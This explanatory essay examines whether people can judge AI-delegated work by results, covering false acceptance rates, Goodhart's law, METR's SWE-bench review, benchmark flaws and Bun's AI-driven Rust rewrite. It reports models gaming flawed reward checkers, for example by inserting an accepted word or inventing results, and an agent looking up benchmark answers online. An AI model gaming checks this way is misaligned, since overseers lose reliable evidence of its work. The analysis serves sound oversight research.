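# Whether people can still evaluate the work they delegate to AI

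## What does it mean to judge AI work by its results?

People who delegate a task can check in two ways whether it was done well. *Judging by results* means deciding whether work is good from its observable outcomes, such as whether a machine runs, the accounts balance or a report reads well, without examining how anyone did it. *Judging the work itself* means examining its steps, reasoning or contents to decide whether it is good. The distinction applies to human work too, but it has become pressing for artificial intelligence because companies now have AI systems write software, run experiments and draft analyses in quantities that few people could read in full.

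A woman buying a house walks through it, sees fresh paint and dry floors, tries the taps and concludes that the house is in good order. A surveyor opens the wall and looks at the beams. Both are carrying out a *check*, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work. The buyer's check has some value because rot often causes cracks or damp, so a house with neither is less likely to have rot than a house with both. But paint can look the same over a sound beam and a rotten one, and a seller who knows that buyers look at the paint has a reason to redo it. If the buyer's walk is the only check, rot that shows no signs is a *silent defect*, a flaw that none of the checks in use reveals.

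In practice, judging work by its results and judging it by inspection overlap. The surveyor opens one wall and infers the state of the rest, and when she holds a damp meter to the plaster, she is also judging by a result. The two methods differ in how much of the work someone has actually looked at.

### Why people settle for results

The obvious reason to judge work by its results is that it usually takes less time and money. The buyer's walk takes half an hour, while the survey takes a professional a day, costs a fee and leaves a hole in the plaster. Judging the work itself also requires expertise that the person delegating often lacks, which may be why she delegated it. For many tasks, the results are enough. Someone who asks an AI system to sort a list of names can see at once whether the list is in order and ask again if it isn't, so reading the script that sorted it would waste her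 time.

People already judge most of what they rely on in modern life by its results. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on how people might lose control of AI systems, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) gave the example of an Amazon warehouse. If someone showed him one, he said, he would have no idea what was going on and would know only that it somehow delivers things. He did not think this was bad in itself, since most people will never understand most things, and he was even willing to accept a world in which only AI systems understand some of them.

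His worry was about what people do once they no longer understand. The less they know about a domain, or the less time they have for its details, the more they fall back on doing what the AI system proposes and seeing what happens. Christiano compared this to breeding: someone selecting organisms looks at how well each one does and ignores how it makes its decisions. Developers can train AI systems in the same way. The system proposes an action, someone carries it out and measures the outcome, and the developers adjust the system towards actions whose measured outcomes people liked. This rewards good work as long as good work is the best way to a good measurement. If people rate code partly by running a few simple tests on it, training can also favour code that makes those tests misbehave, and a person who does not understand the mechanism will rate that code highly. Christiano called this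 plausible rather than established, and expected clear experimental evidence to appear beforehand if the problem was real. (He had already told a story in 2021 in which people come to evaluate by results and gradually lose control.)

### Is checking easier than producing?

People who delegate work often assume, though they seldom say so, that checking work is easier than producing it. If that were true in general, it would hardly matter that AI systems do work people could not do, because people could still check the results.

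For some tasks, checking an answer is plainly easier than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a few minutes and no talent for puzzles, because it only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 is right. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems in which a correct solution can be verified quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most of them believe that some problems in this class cannot be solved comparably quickly.

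The sudoku is a special case under this definition because its rules are complete, everyone agreed on them beforehand, and everything needed to check a solution against them is on the page. Much of the work people would like to give AI systems lacks at least one of these features.

A large program, for example, is correct only if it works on every input it might ever receive. Even a small function that takes two 64-bit numbers, a standard size on current computers, has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 10²² years. Testers therefore try a sample. One failing input proves the program wrong, but no feasible number of passing inputs proves it right, so rejecting the program can be much easier than accepting it. Checking becomes easy again if somebody writes down exactly what the program must do and supplies a mathematical proof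 that it does so, because a computer can check the proof line by line. The proof doesn't show whether the written requirement captures what the users need, so somebody still has to judge that.

People have to decide whether to follow a long-term plan before they can see its results. Even after thirty years, an investment plan has produced only one outcome, which depends a good deal on luck. To judge the plan today, a reviewer has to forecast the same markets as the planner and think of alternatives the planner left out, which is a large part of the planner's own job.

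A safety argument, meaning a case that a system will not cause serious harm in conditions it has not yet faced, is even harder to check. Every step can be correct while the argument omits the one failure that matters, and to find the omission, the checker has to think of that failure herself. A record without accidents is only limited evidence of safety, because an unsafe system can also go without accidents for a while.

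Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reach a similar view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, drawing on the study of how people supervise automated systems. They note that users of generative AI have to evaluate long texts and programs that "often have no single correct answer to check against". They go further and claim that people cannot reliably find an AI system's errors by reviewing its outputs alone, and that tests before release cannot cover everything because developers build these systems to act without step-by-step instructions. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments for the claim about outputs. But it is hard to dispute that such work often has no single correct answer, which is enough to show that "checking is easier" has to be argued task by task.

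### How programmers check code

Software is where people have delegated most to AI and where the checks are most explicit, so a few of its terms are needed.

A *test suite* is a set of programs that run a piece of software and compare its behaviour with what its developers expect. It can only catch errors that show up in the cases it includes. Suppose a shop's website has a function that applies discounts. A test might give it a price of 200 and a discount of 10 per cent, and pass if the answer is 180. A function that subtracts 20 from every price would also pass. A second test, with a price of 50 and the same discount, would expose the error, because the function would return 30 instead of 45.

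Programmers on a shared project normally propose a change to the common code by submitting a *pull request*. In *code review*, another programmer reads the change, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. Once approved, the change can be merged, or added to the common code. Some checks are automated and run before or during the review. Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that a submission can trigger tests, a scan for security weaknesses and a trial of whether the new code works with the rest. If a problem appears after the merge, the team can undo the change, which is called a *rollback*.

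A test suite checks code by its results. Code review is supposed to assess the code itself, but a reviewer may read every line or may just see that the tests passed and click "approve". Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversaw coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps with little intervention. Those developers took the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would go on to do. They also tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, each of which checks one small part of a program. A reviewer who approves code on that assumption is judging it by its results.

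### How much work people now delegate

AI agents started more than 40 per cent of all pull requests on GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, from the Japanese trade site @IT, puts the number that agents started in September at 110 million, about six times the March figure. It also reports that 90 per cent of pull requests with signs of an agent's involvement were merged into the common code within two weeks, against about 86 per cent of the others. In February the agents' rate was 83 per cent, lower than the rate for the others. A merge shows only that a change was accepted. The agents' rate could have risen because their code improved, because reviewers became less strict, or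 because people gave agents easier changes, so the rise doesn't prove that agents now write better code than people.

Individual companies report higher shares, each using its own definition. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the generated code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Later that year, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called that number "meaningless" because AI by then influenced every part of the code that Google's engineers touched (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*).

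Google has moved from counting what AI produces to judging it by results. In the four weeks after the company launched Argon, its newest AI model, engineers submitted 30 per cent more changes and rollbacks fell by a third, according to Pichai's remarks in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Mint cautions that these numbers do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last. Engineers roll a change back when they notice something wrong with it, so the measure misses faults that nobody has noticed. Fewer rollbacks could mean better code, or faults that take longer than four weeks to notice.

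Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports the highest share of AI-written code. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it states that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Rai adds in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the engineers now spend more time directing and reviewing than writing code line by line. The filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or state how much of Claude's code is used without human changes. Infobae makes both points in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), and notes that Anthropic itself admits that no outside party has verified several of its operating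 metrics. Anthropic also sells Claude as a programming tool, so the 90 per cent figure helps advertise its product.

Google's 75 per cent and Anthropic's 90 per cent are not directly comparable, and neither is necessarily typical of the industry. EconoTimes sets Google's figure beside a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole, but there is little doubt that it is rising.

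Delegation has also spread from writing code to doing research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. Each week, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, and about 50 cases went to a person. The system checks for dangerous behaviour rather than poor work, but the figures suggest that people review little of the agents' activity through it.

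OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeeded in 79 per cent of cases at monitoring the training of models, but in only 29 per cent at building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the rise. The staff still consider themselves better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them thought he was still better at choosing which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

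Outside the AI companies, a wider range of people are using AI, and for longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Growth was fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These are estimates by an automated system, in a paper written largely by OpenAI staff. Still, new users who cannot read code can judge a program Codex writes for them only by its results.

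Good results should reassure people less the more often unsound work would also have produced them. At what point can people no longer tell good work from bad by the results they see, and what happens if they keep relying on those results anyway?

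## When do good results stop showing that the work was good?

How strongly passing a check indicates good work depends on the check's *false acceptance rate*, the share of unsound work it lets through. People seldom know this rate, because flawed work that passes looks to them like sound work.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 100 pieces of work, 50 of them sound, and all the sound work passes the check. If the false acceptance rate is 5 per cent, an average of 2.5 unsound pieces also pass, so about 95 per cent of the passed work is sound (50 of 52.5 pieces). If the rate is 60 per cent, an average of 30 unsound pieces pass, and only 62.5 per cent of the passed work is sound (50 of 80 pieces).

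This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If *p* is the share of work that was sound before the check, *t* the share of sound work that passes and *f* the false acceptance rate, then the share of passed work that is sound is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Equivalently, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is sound by *t*/*f*. In the example, that factor is 20 when *f* is 5 per cent and less than 2 when *f* is 60 per cent. If unsound work passes as often as sound work, the factor is 1 and a pass is no evidence that the work is sound.

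| Sound before the check | Sound after a pass, 5% false acceptance | 60% false acceptance | 100% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 16% | 10% |

On harder tasks, the producer tends to get less right, and the check tends to cover a smaller share of what could go wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expect tests to become sparser and less faithful as programming problems get harder, until passing may have almost nothing to do with whether a program works. This is a forecast, but its direction is plausible.

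The false acceptance rate also depends on who produced the work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used a standard set of 164 short programming problems and counted a program as wrong if it failed a test suite much larger than the original. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, 1.5 per cent passed the original tests. For GPT-4o, a far stronger model from 2024, 31 per cent did. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost in step with ability, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

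A passing program can still deserve more trust when it comes from a stronger model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that a smaller share of passing programs were wrong when the model was stronger. This can be true even if a stronger model's wrong programs pass more often. Suppose the weak model gets 10 per cent of programs right and the strong one 90 per cent, and all correct programs pass. With Iyengar's false acceptance rates, about 12 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3 per cent of the strong model's. But a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 67 for the weak model and by only about 3 for the strong one. Most of the confidence in the strong model's code comes from its record of being right, which somebody has to have established in another way.

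### Retrying until the check passes

An AI system can easily retry a task, so developers often let it run until the tests pass. With the check that accepts 60 per cent of unsound solutions, the system's first attempt at 100 tasks produces 50 sound solutions that pass, 30 unsound ones that pass, and 20 failures. It retries the 20 and gets 10 sound passes, 6 unsound passes and 4 failures. After three rounds, more than 99 of the 100 tasks have a passing solution, and after enough rounds they all do. But the share of passing solutions that are sound stays at 62.5 per cent throughout.

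Iyengar gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is both sound and accepted, and *s* is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of ending up with a sound, accepted solution after at most *N* attempts is (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change *a*/*s*, the share of accepted solutions that are sound. In the example, retrying raises the number of sound solutions from 50 to 62.5, but it also raises the number of unsound ones that someone will rely on from 30 to 37.5.

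This assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, retrying lowers the share of passing solutions that are sound. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90 per cent of attempts sound, and half are hard, with 10 per cent of attempts sound. The average is still 50 per cent, and 62.5 per cent of first-round passes are sound. But hard tasks are retried more often, and most of them eventually pass with an unsound solution. Once every task has passed, only about 55 per cent of the solutions are sound.

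Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. The tasks split into easy and hard ones, and as the number of attempts went up, wrong programs made up a growing share of those that passed. The share rose steeply for some models and gradually for others. The researchers counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed as a loss. When the loss was four times the gain, it was best for all four models in that comparison to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. When the loss was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The exception they name is a mathematical proof checker, which accepts no invalid proofs, so it is safe to keep trying until it accepts one.

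### Rewarding the pass

The example so far assumes that the producer doesn't respond to the check. If a programmer instead changes each failing program just enough to pass, all 100 pieces pass, including the 50 unsound ones, and the false acceptance rate is 100 per cent. A pass then gives no information about whether a piece is sound, because the chance is still 50 per cent, as it was before the check.

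Selection can have the same effect without anybody intending it. Suppose a company tests 100 AI systems, of which 50 always do sound work and pass the check. Of the other 50, 47 fail and three do unsound work that always passes. The company keeps the 53 that pass, which raises the share of sound systems from 50 to 94 per cent. But repeating the check can't distinguish the three unsound systems from the 50 sound ones, because they all pass every time. If the three take shortcuts that make them faster than the sound systems, and the company favours the fastest systems, it will use those three more and more.

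Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used reinforcement learning, the kind of training on measured outcomes that Christiano described, on long sums with known answers, and deliberately built flaws into the check that scored the answers. When the check also accepted answers that were merely close, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50 of 500. True accuracy then stalled below the level that the same models reached with a correct check. In other runs, the check accepted any answer containing a certain word. With one such word, a model added it to mostly correct work, and its true accuracy stalled. With another, the model began giving answers with made-up results, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero.

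A check that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still lead to a worse result. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the check accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the check's initial error rate, but training ended up worse.

Random errors did much less damage. When the researchers flipped verdicts at random, training took longer but ended at a similar accuracy. Rad and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that treats training as a kind of natural selection between sound and unsound ways of answering. In the model, the direction of selection depends only on *J* = *t* − *f*, where *t* is how often sound work passes and *f* is how often unsound work does. If *J* is positive, the unsound share shrinks towards zero, and random errors only slow this down. If *J* is zero, nothing improves,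 and if it is negative, unsound work takes over. The check with a 60 per cent false acceptance rate has a *J* of 0.4. Passing it is poor evidence that any single piece of work is sound, but on this account the check could still train a producer to do sound work, provided its errors are random.

That proviso is hard to meet for software tests. A test suite has the same gaps on every run, so a faulty program that passes once will pass again, and training can reinforce whatever produced it. But a gap does harm only if the producer hits it often enough. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the damage depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the producer can find and repeat the error. They cite a case in which programming tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training score while accuracy on better tests stayed the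 same, and the false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the same family (Alibaba's Qwen), most of the tasks were mathematical, and none covered training agents on long tasks. A person's approval can also be the check, and in at least one experiment, training a model on it led people to accept more wrong answers.

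### Does optimising a proxy always do harm?

This problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A *proxy* is a measure that stands in for what people actually want, as test results stand in for working software. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, lists four ways a proxy can fail, crediting the list to Manheim and Garrabrant. A score is partly luck, so the top scorer was probably lucky. The link between score and quality may hold in the ordinary range but break down at the extremes. Someone may raise the score directly, without changing what used to produce it. Or a producer with other aims may learn what the evaluator looks at and tailor the work to that.

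Optimisation is not always harmful. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when it is, starting from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the value of an outcome depends on several features, the proxy measures only some of them, and resources are limited. Maximising the proxy then drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

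In Neth's example, an outcome has two features, and each gets harder to raise as it increases. People care about the sum of the two, but the proxy measures only the first. The best achievable outcome has both at about 3.3. Maximising the proxy raises the first to about 4.25 and lowers the second to zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4.

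Neth gives conditions for two kinds of harm. Optimising the proxy misses the best outcome if every best outcome needs at least some unmeasured feature above its minimum. It leaves people worse off than before if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and losing it would outweigh anything the proxy could gain. A university department that rewards the number of papers may do better at first and worse once its members publish variations of the same paper. Something similar could happen at a company that rewards code for passing tests while nobody measures how secure it is or how easily the next programmer can change it. If the code was bad in all these respects to begin with, optimising for the tests will probably improve it.

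The theorem concerns the long run and does not establish how soon the harm arrives. One remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising when things start to get worse. That requires someone who can tell when this happens without relying on the proxy.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare, since an extreme score may then reflect an extreme error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) builds on this by adding a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays informative however far people optimize it and the goal also reaches its maximum.

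### Rare failures and late ones

A system can have a long accident-free record and still carry a high risk of accidents, even when nobody has tried to beat the check. Suppose a system has run for 60 months without a serious accident. If the chance of one is *q* in each month, independently of the others, the chance of 60 clean months is (1 − *q*)^60. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *q* at the value that would produce a record this clean only 5 per cent of the time. For *n* months without an accident, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 60 months it is about 5 per cent a month, and a system with that risk has a nearly one in two chance of a serious accident in the coming year.

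The true risk may be far lower, but the record can't show whether it is. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand per month would take about 3,000 clean months, or 250 years.

Selection makes clean records less informative still. Among 1,000 systems that each carry a 5 per cent monthly risk, about 46 will get through five years without an accident by luck, and someone who chooses by track record will choose from among them. (A theorem in finance shows that fund managers without skill can produce such records on purpose.)

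The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the future. If a trading program fails only in a market crash, five calm years do not test it for that failure. More complex systems have more conditions that past trials may have missed. A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interact badly, and a system of 100 parts has 4,950, many of which may interact only in unusual circumstances.

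Some failures are certain to happen, but only after a long delay. Suppose a design flaw takes two years to show, and a company moves to a new AI system every six months. When the first failures appear, the company has already accepted two years of work with the same kind of flaw. It has also replaced the system that made the flawed work several times, so the failures are evidence about a system it no longer uses. The company could not have learned about the flaw from a first year without failures, because the flaw could not have shown by then. These delays tend to be longer for larger and longer-lived work, which leaves more time for other changes that could explain the failure.

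Other failures never become known to the people who judge the work. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on human review of AI output, that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, 50 of them flawed, and its reviewers find 40 of the flawed ones. The next year it receives 10,000 reports, 500 of them flawed, and the overstretched reviewers again find 40. The office knows of the same number of flawed reports as before, but the number it missed has risen from 10 to 460.

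### Several checks with the same blind spot

Adding more checks can make up for a weak one if they don't all miss the same flaws. Suppose three checks each accept 60 per cent of unsound work. If their errors are independent, about 22 per cent of unsound work (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) passes all three, and passed work in the original example is sound 82 per cent of the time instead of 62.5. If all three miss the same flaws, 60 per cent of unsound work still passes, and the share of passed work that is sound stays at 62.5 per cent.

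In most real cases, the checks miss some of the same flaws but not all of them. Suppose half of all unsound work has a flaw that none of the checks covers, and each check independently accepts 20 per cent of the other half. Each check alone then accepts 60 per cent of unsound work. Requiring work to pass more checks lowers that rate towards 50 per cent but never below it.

Iyengar's data show how much judges' errors can overlap when the judges are language models. Eight models judged 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and accepted about half on average. In a third of cases, at least six judges accepted the wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about 15 per cent of cases. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, therefore barely changed how many of the system's final answers were right. On a set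 of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which nine judges built on leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

As work gets harder, fewer people or systems can check it. Those that can are likely to have learned from the same sources and to rely on the same assumptions, so independent checks become scarce where people need them most.

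### When results are still good evidence

A weather service that forecasts tomorrow's rain learns the next day whether it was right. Each station gives it 365 results a year, the rain gauge doesn't depend on the forecasting model, and nobody can change the weather to match the forecast. When feedback is this fast, frequent, independent and hard to fake, people can judge a forecasting system by its results even if no one understands how it works. But if the service also estimates how bad the worst flood of the next hundred years will be, its record on daily rain is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

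Training on a result is also safe when the result is the goal itself. If the owners of a chess program want only that it win games under the rules, training it to win can't sacrifice anything they want but don't measure. Automatic checkers that compare a mathematical answer with a known solution come close to measuring the goal itself. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 per cent of the answers these rule-based checkers accept are correct, although the checkers also reject roughly one correct answer in ten. Those rejections waste effort but don't make a pass less reliable.

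Where the feedback is worse than this, people can keep a second, more thorough check that isn't used to choose or train the producer. The larger test suites in the programming studies were such a check, and without them nobody would have noticed the wrong programs that passed the smaller ones. Iyengar also recommends measuring a check's errors again whenever the producer changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI checker's false acceptance rate rose from 32 to 83 per cent as the models it checked got stronger. But to measure that rate, someone has to know which pieces of work were unsound, either from judging some of the work directly or from planting the flaws on purpose.

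## Does passing its tests show that AI-written software is sound?

Passing its tests is only limited evidence that AI-written software is sound. Experienced programmers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed automated tests would have rejected about half of them, some for poor style and some because the code did not do what it was supposed to do.

### What maintainers made of code that passed

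METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published that result in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a *benchmark* (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models) of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the project has already merged a human programmer's solution. An AI agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own change. An automated grader then tests the change. A model's score is the share of problems on which its change passes.

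METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 of the problems. For each one they either accepted it or asked for a revision and gave their main reason. The agents ran on five models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, though it admits they may have guessed from the style or recognised human solutions already in their own projects.

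Maintainers' decisions to accept code are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers now accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model whose changes were accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap ranged from about 18 to 43 points across the three projects.

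The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad change. The second assumption raises the estimated share of good AI changes. If maintainers mistakenly accept one in ten bad changes, about 41 per cent of the changes from the model with the 34 per cent acceptance rate are good, rather than 50 per cent.

METR also converted the results into task lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only half of those that take about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The exact lengths are uncertain because most problems in the benchmark take similar amounts of time, but METR is confident that the tests overstate the length by a lot.

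METR is much less confident that the gap between scores from the tests and scores from the maintainers is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the difference is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. The gap narrowed in one of the three projects.

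The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could have fixed many of the problems. Agents' pull requests fare much better on GitHub, perhaps partly because somebody guided the agent and corrected its first attempt.

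Other features of the study made things easier for the agents. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests. The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average. On the other hand, the maintainers could not run their usual automated checks, which might have made them more cautious. Models have improved considerably since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that newer ones might do better, so the "about half" figure describes models from 2024 and 2025.

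### Bad style or broken code?

A maintainer may reject a change that works. METR separates poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignores the project's conventions, from two kinds of malfunction. Some changes solved the problem but broke something else in the project. Others failed to solve the problem or had bugs, although they had passed the tests meant to show that they solved it.

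The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing changes failed to do their main job. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems where earlier models had failed, with poor code quality as the maintainers' only complaint. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did.

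METR examined whether maintainers had rejected good work over minor faults. It asked them how close, as a percentage, each change was to something they would merge, and counted anything above 80 per cent as a pass. About 85 per cent of the human solutions met this low standard. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Many of the rejected changes therefore needed more than minor fixes, though a maintainer could also give a low rating to working code that was badly written.

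Fewer than half of the passing changes therefore malfunctioned, as far as the maintainers could tell by reading them. Code that works but is hard to follow is still a problem because it makes the next change slower and riskier, which a test of the program's current behavior can't measure.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject correct work, but METR found little of this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the grader, covering 27 problems, and judged that the grader had rejected a valid solution for only one problem.

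OpenAI found tests that rejected correct solutions much more often than METR did in the same benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February 2026 that OpenAI was giving the benchmark up. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had such tests. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have faulty tests. Its figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500. METR's sample was small and was not random either.

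OpenAI also complained that models had seen the answers. The benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and many had ended up in the models' training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Passing the tests this way is poor evidence of how a model would handle a problem nobody has solved yet.

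OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the successor's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes these tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading because they were adapted from real software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. Solutions could pass some tests only if they used the same names as the original programmer's code, which the task description did not mention.

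Tests that reject correct work can make a pass less trustworthy, though they usually don't. If a task requires a name that the agent has no way of working out, an agent that solves the problem honestly will almost always fail, so a pass is a reason to suspect that the agent had seen the original solution.

There is evidence that agents looked answers up. Hyrax (2026), a software company, reports an investigation by Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Cursor examined one model's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro. The model, Claude Opus 4.8 Max, had retrieved the fix from the web or the project's stored record of past changes in 63 per cent of them. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks really were unsolvable, solving all the others would give a score of 76 to 85 per cent, so 87.1 per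 cent would be hard to reach without looking up answers.

The 63 per cent figure overstates how much the model depended on retrieval. It corresponds to about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when retrieval became impossible. The model could apparently have produced a working solution itself for most of the fixes it copied, but nobody could have told which ones from the test results alone.

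Missing test cases, overly strict tests and leaked answers all affect the same SWE-bench score, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. Leaked answers are less of a risk for a company that writes tests for its own unpublished code, but those tests can still miss cases nobody thought to include.

### A million lines in eleven days

Benchmark tasks involve a few lines of code in a project that people already understand. In May 2026, AI agents rewrote an entire program, and the people responsible for it relied far more on tests.

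The program was Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes the rewrite in detail. Sumner is not neutral, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and its AI model Claude did the rewriting.

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a programming language in which programmers release memory by hand. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If they release the same memory twice, or keep using it after releasing it, the program may crash. Bun had many such bugs. The language Rust releases most memory automatically, and its *compiler*, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects most code that would misuse memory.

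The Zig code was 535,496 lines long, excluding comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to translate it. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model, working at once under his supervision, finished in 11 days. He asked for an almost mechanical translation so that the new version would behave like the old one and his team would recognise the code.

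Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to find reasons it was wrong. In one case they caught code that freed memory that another component still needed, even though the code had compiled and looked plausible. The compiler was a second check, and at first it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix.

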